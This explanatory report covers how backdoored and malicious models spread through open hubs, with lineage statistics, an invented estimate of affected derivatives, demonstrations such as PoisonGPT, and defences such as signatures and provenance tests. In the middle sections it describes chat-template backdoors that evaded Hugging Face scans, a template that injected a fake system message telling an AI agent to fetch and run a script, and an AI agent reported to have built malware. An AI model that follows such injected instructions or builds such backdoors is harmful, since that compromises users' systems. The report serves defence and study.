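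Most model families are wide and shallow. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between a fine-tune and its parent. Of these fine-tunes, 40,922 (about 21%) had a known grandparent and 10,965 (about 6%) a known great-grandparent, although a few lines reached nearly 40 generations. Adapters and quantized copies rarely had descendants, and merges were much less common than other derivatives.

Fine-tuning is also concentrated on a few bases. The same data contain 119.8 million pairs of fine-tunes with a common parent. Each pair gives two models a sibling, so the 191,072 fine-tunes have about 1,250 siblings each on average. Many have far fewer, because a few very popular bases dominate this average. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found about 17,500 models in the connected group around Mistral-7B alone. It also found that merged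 language models had 30% more influence than their unmerged siblings, measured by downloads of their descendants, so merges may matter more than their rarity suggests.

### Missing relatives

All these counts omit derivatives whose makers did not name a parent. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* counted 568,496 models with a declared base and about 1.35 million without one. Some of the latter are new base models, but if even a tenth were undeclared derivatives, the total number of derivatives would be almost a quarter higher than the declared number.

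People who publish or use these models also have trouble tracing them. In a survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), only 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of users had managed to trace the lineage of a model they wanted to reuse. Many blamed the lack of a standard format or inconsistent model names. To check which base model a model came from, respondents relied on its description and the uploader's reputation, not on technical tests.

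Derivatives also tend to have less documentation than their parent models. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card was about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

These family trees also leave out models that helped write or select another model's training data. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) searched for these dependencies and found 409 upstream artifacts for Olmo 3 Instruct, some of them eight steps away. Across all the models studied, Hugging Face cards were the only source for 7.3% of the links. *Model Maps* (2026) proposes a standard way to document such ancestry, but its team had to map the first 15 model families by hand.

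### Estimating the number of affected models

If N_k is the number of descendants of kind k, and s_k is the share of them that keep the backdoor, then

affected models = Σ_k N_k s_k

The table gives an invented example with 1,000 descendants.

| Kind of derivative | Number | Share that keep the backdoor | Affected models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 600 | 0.95 | 570 |
| Fine-tunes | 300 | 0.40 | 120 |
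| Merges | 100 | 0.20 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.71 | 710 |

Hub records can supply a minimum for each count in the formula, but the shares of derivatives that keep a backdoor are guesses. Experiments measure the attack success rate (ASR) in a few derivatives that researchers made themselves, not the share of all derivatives that keep the backdoor. If ten fine-tunes each have an ASR of 40%, for example, all ten are still dangerous. Anyone using the formula must first decide how high a derivative's ASR has to be for it to count as keeping the backdoor.

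The high share for adapters fits the experiments in which word and sentence triggers in a frozen base stayed almost fully effective after LoRA training. The share for fine-tunes is much less certain, because attack success rates after full fine-tuning ranged from 9% to nearly 100%. The total is 620 if that share is 0.1 and 860 if it is 0.9.

The share for merges depends on where the backdoor is. A value of 0.2 is plausible if the compromised model is one of several fine-tunes of a clean base that are averaged together. But if the backdoor is in the base that all the merged models share, averaging does not dilute it. With a share of 0.95, the total would be 785.

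The example also leaves out quantized copies and distilled students. Quantization changes each weight only slightly, so many backdoors would probably survive it. Hub records do not show how many distilled students there are.

Most uploads have no descendants. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) followed 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged, and found that only 136 had any recorded fine-tunes. Those 136 had 419 fine-tunes in total, 206 of which came from just four models. An unknown attacker's upload is therefore likely to have no recorded fine-tunes, but a compromised release from a popular developer could have thousands.

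These flags mostly concern unsafe files, and the database's "backdoor" category means a malicious change to a model's architecture, not to its trained weights. Only 43 of the 419 children were also flagged. That figure is weak evidence of how backdoors in weights spread, because a developer who saves a model's weights in a safer file format can remove malicious code but will still copy a backdoor in the weights.

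### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers have shown several times that a hub can distribute altered weights. In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, to give a false answer about the first person on the Moon and otherwise behave normally. It uploaded the edited model, called PoisonGPT, under an account name that differed by one letter from the name of the original developer, EleutherAI. PoisonGPT had no separate trigger, because the question itself produced the false answer.

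Attackers can also exploit a developer's reputation by taking over an abandoned account name. In 2025 researchers at Palo Alto Networks showed that after a user deleted a Hugging Face account, another person could register the name and upload a different model at the same address. Software that fetched the model by name would then download the replacement.

More recent work concerns adapters. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, used LoRA to backdoor five open models so that they inserted malicious code into particular software projects but otherwise behaved normally. In November 2026, CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* described a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. Security companies evidently take the threat seriously, but a detection method doesn't show that criminals have published such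 models.

Attackers also put malicious code in model files, which is a different threat. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates this malware, which runs when someone loads a file, from hidden behavior that a model has learned. The malware often exploits pickle, a Python file format. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) explains that a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and one of these can call any function, including one that runs system commands. The safetensors format stores only a model's numbers and a description of them.

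Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes model files on Hugging Face that installed remote-control software when a user loaded them. In *Malicious ML Model Report*, Ali (2026) found files named as LoRA weights that collected sensitive data and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had marked them as unsafe, but anyone could still download them at the time of the report.

In November 2026 the security company JFrog found a supposed Llama fine-tune that was really a program for stealing passwords and keys. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent had built and uploaded it. A second upload from the same account contained no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The site disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

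None of these real attacks used a backdoor in trained weights. The documented cases of such backdoors on Hugging Face come from researchers, including Shen's team, which openly labeled its uploads. The lack of documented criminal cases is weak evidence that criminals have not tried it, because malicious code leaves traces that a scanner can recognize, while someone looking for a backdoor in weights usually has to find it without knowing the trigger.

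### What hub scanners examine

Hugging Face automatically checks uploaded models for known malware, unsafe pickle instructions, problems in model file formats and vulnerabilities in binary files. These four checks inspect files for dangerous code but don't test whether the model behaves differently when a trigger is present.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested these checks with a backdoor in the chat template, a short program that arranges a conversation into the text a model reads. The backdoor was not malware and did not change the weights. GGUF, a popular format for quantized models, stores the template in the same file as the weights. The team changed the template to add a hidden instruction to the model's input when the user's message contained a trigger phrase. Without the phrase, the input was identical to what the original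 template would produce.

A template that asked for subtle errors lowered accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% across 18 models when the trigger was present. The poisoned models the team uploaded passed every Hugging Face scan. The team reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the work was published.

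Unlike a backdoor in weights, a poisoned template spreads wherever someone copies the template, whatever happens to the weights, and replacing the template removes the backdoor completely. A user can check a downloaded template by comparing it with the original developer's version. Fogel and colleagues warn that this would raise many false alarms, because companies often customize templates for good reasons. A hub could reduce the work by reviewing each distinct template only once. In April 2026, Hugging Face had about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files, but these contained only 3,130 different templates.

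Attackers were using poisoned templates by November 2026. Düzgün found five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. In three of them, a trigger phrase made the template add a fake system message that told an AI agent to download and run a script. The other two had a Windows program hidden after the weights, where model software never reads. Their uploader later changed the templates so that the model's answers began with a command that would start the program if a user ran it. To a user, the trigger-phrase attack looks like a backdoor in the model, but it came from the template rather than the weights.

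Scanning weights for backdoors across a whole hub would be much harder, because adapter detectors often fail on unfamiliar kinds of adapter and would raise too many false alarms at that scale.

### Signatures and provenance tests

A digital signature can protect users from impostors and altered files. The publisher computes a short code, called a hash, from the model's files and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the files came from the holder of the private key and have not changed since. No one without EleutherAI's private key could have signed PoisonGPT's files as EleutherAI. A signed GGUF file would also fail the check if someone had changed its template after signing.

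A signature shows who published a model but not whether it has a backdoor. If a trusted developer unknowingly fine-tunes a poisoned base, the signature on the result will still be valid. A signature also applies only to the exact files signed, so the original developer's signature stops matching after any fine-tuning, merging or quantization. Each new publisher would have to sign the derivative and name its parents. Fogel and colleagues report that people redistribute GGUF files without signatures or records of how the files were made. Users would also have to check signatures, and Nguyen and colleagues found no such checks in the recurring patterns of code that used the flagged models.

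When the records are missing, a tester can look for family resemblance in the models' answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same random prompts to a suspected parent f and child g and measure how often their next tokens agree:

μ = (1/T) Σ_j 1[ f(x_j) = g(x_j) ]

T is the number of prompts, and the bracket equals 1 when the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the test compares μ to the child's rates of agreement with several control models. Suppose the child matches the suspected parent on 560 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 480. If we treat the two counts as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points. The 8-point difference is more than three times that, which is good evidence of descent.

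Nikolić and colleagues ran the test on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Of the parent–child pairs it reported, 90% to 95% were real, and it found 80% to 90% of all real pairs. The test works without access to weights or a planted fingerprint. But they did not evaluate it against people who try to hide a model's origin, and heavy fine-tuning can also erase the resemblance between parent and child.

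The test would be less precise across a whole hub, where nearly all models are unrelated to the suspect. Suppose a base has 1,000 descendants among 3 million other models. If the test flags 85% of the descendants and 0.1% of the rest, it will flag 850 descendants and 3,000 unrelated models. Only 22% of the flagged models would be descendants.

### Recalling a compromised model

Provenance testing can narrow the search to a compromised model's likely descendants, but it cannot show whether they kept the backdoor. Investigators who know the trigger can try it on each of these models to find which are still dangerous. A model that does not respond may still contain a weakened backdoor, so investigators would need to test each one with many prompts.

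Hugging Face is best placed to warn people, because it can contact uploaders and look up models that list the compromised one as their base. It can also disable repositories. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* described the company in 2023 as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. But Hugging Face cannot use its records to find derived models whose uploaders never declared the base model, and it does not control copies on other sites.

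By November 29, 2026, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories containing the malicious GGUF models. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that one of the malicious files was still available that day on Ollama, another model download site, where the page showed 173 downloads. Disabling the repositories also did not remove copies people had already downloaded.

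*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that an adapter needs the exact base model it was trained on. Withdrawing a base model would therefore stop new users from running its adapters unless they found a copy of the base elsewhere. The developer could publish a repaired base, but existing adapters might not work properly with it. Full fine-tunes and merges have their own complete weights, so they would keep working, whether or not they carried the backdoor, until someone found and removed each one.

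Private copies of a compromised model are the hardest to reach. In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write that Meta reported over a billion downloads of its Llama models by March 2025, and that people can run and alter downloaded models without leaving any record with the provider. If a model were compromised, a public warning might reach some of these users, but neither the developer nor the hub could tell how many had stopped using it.
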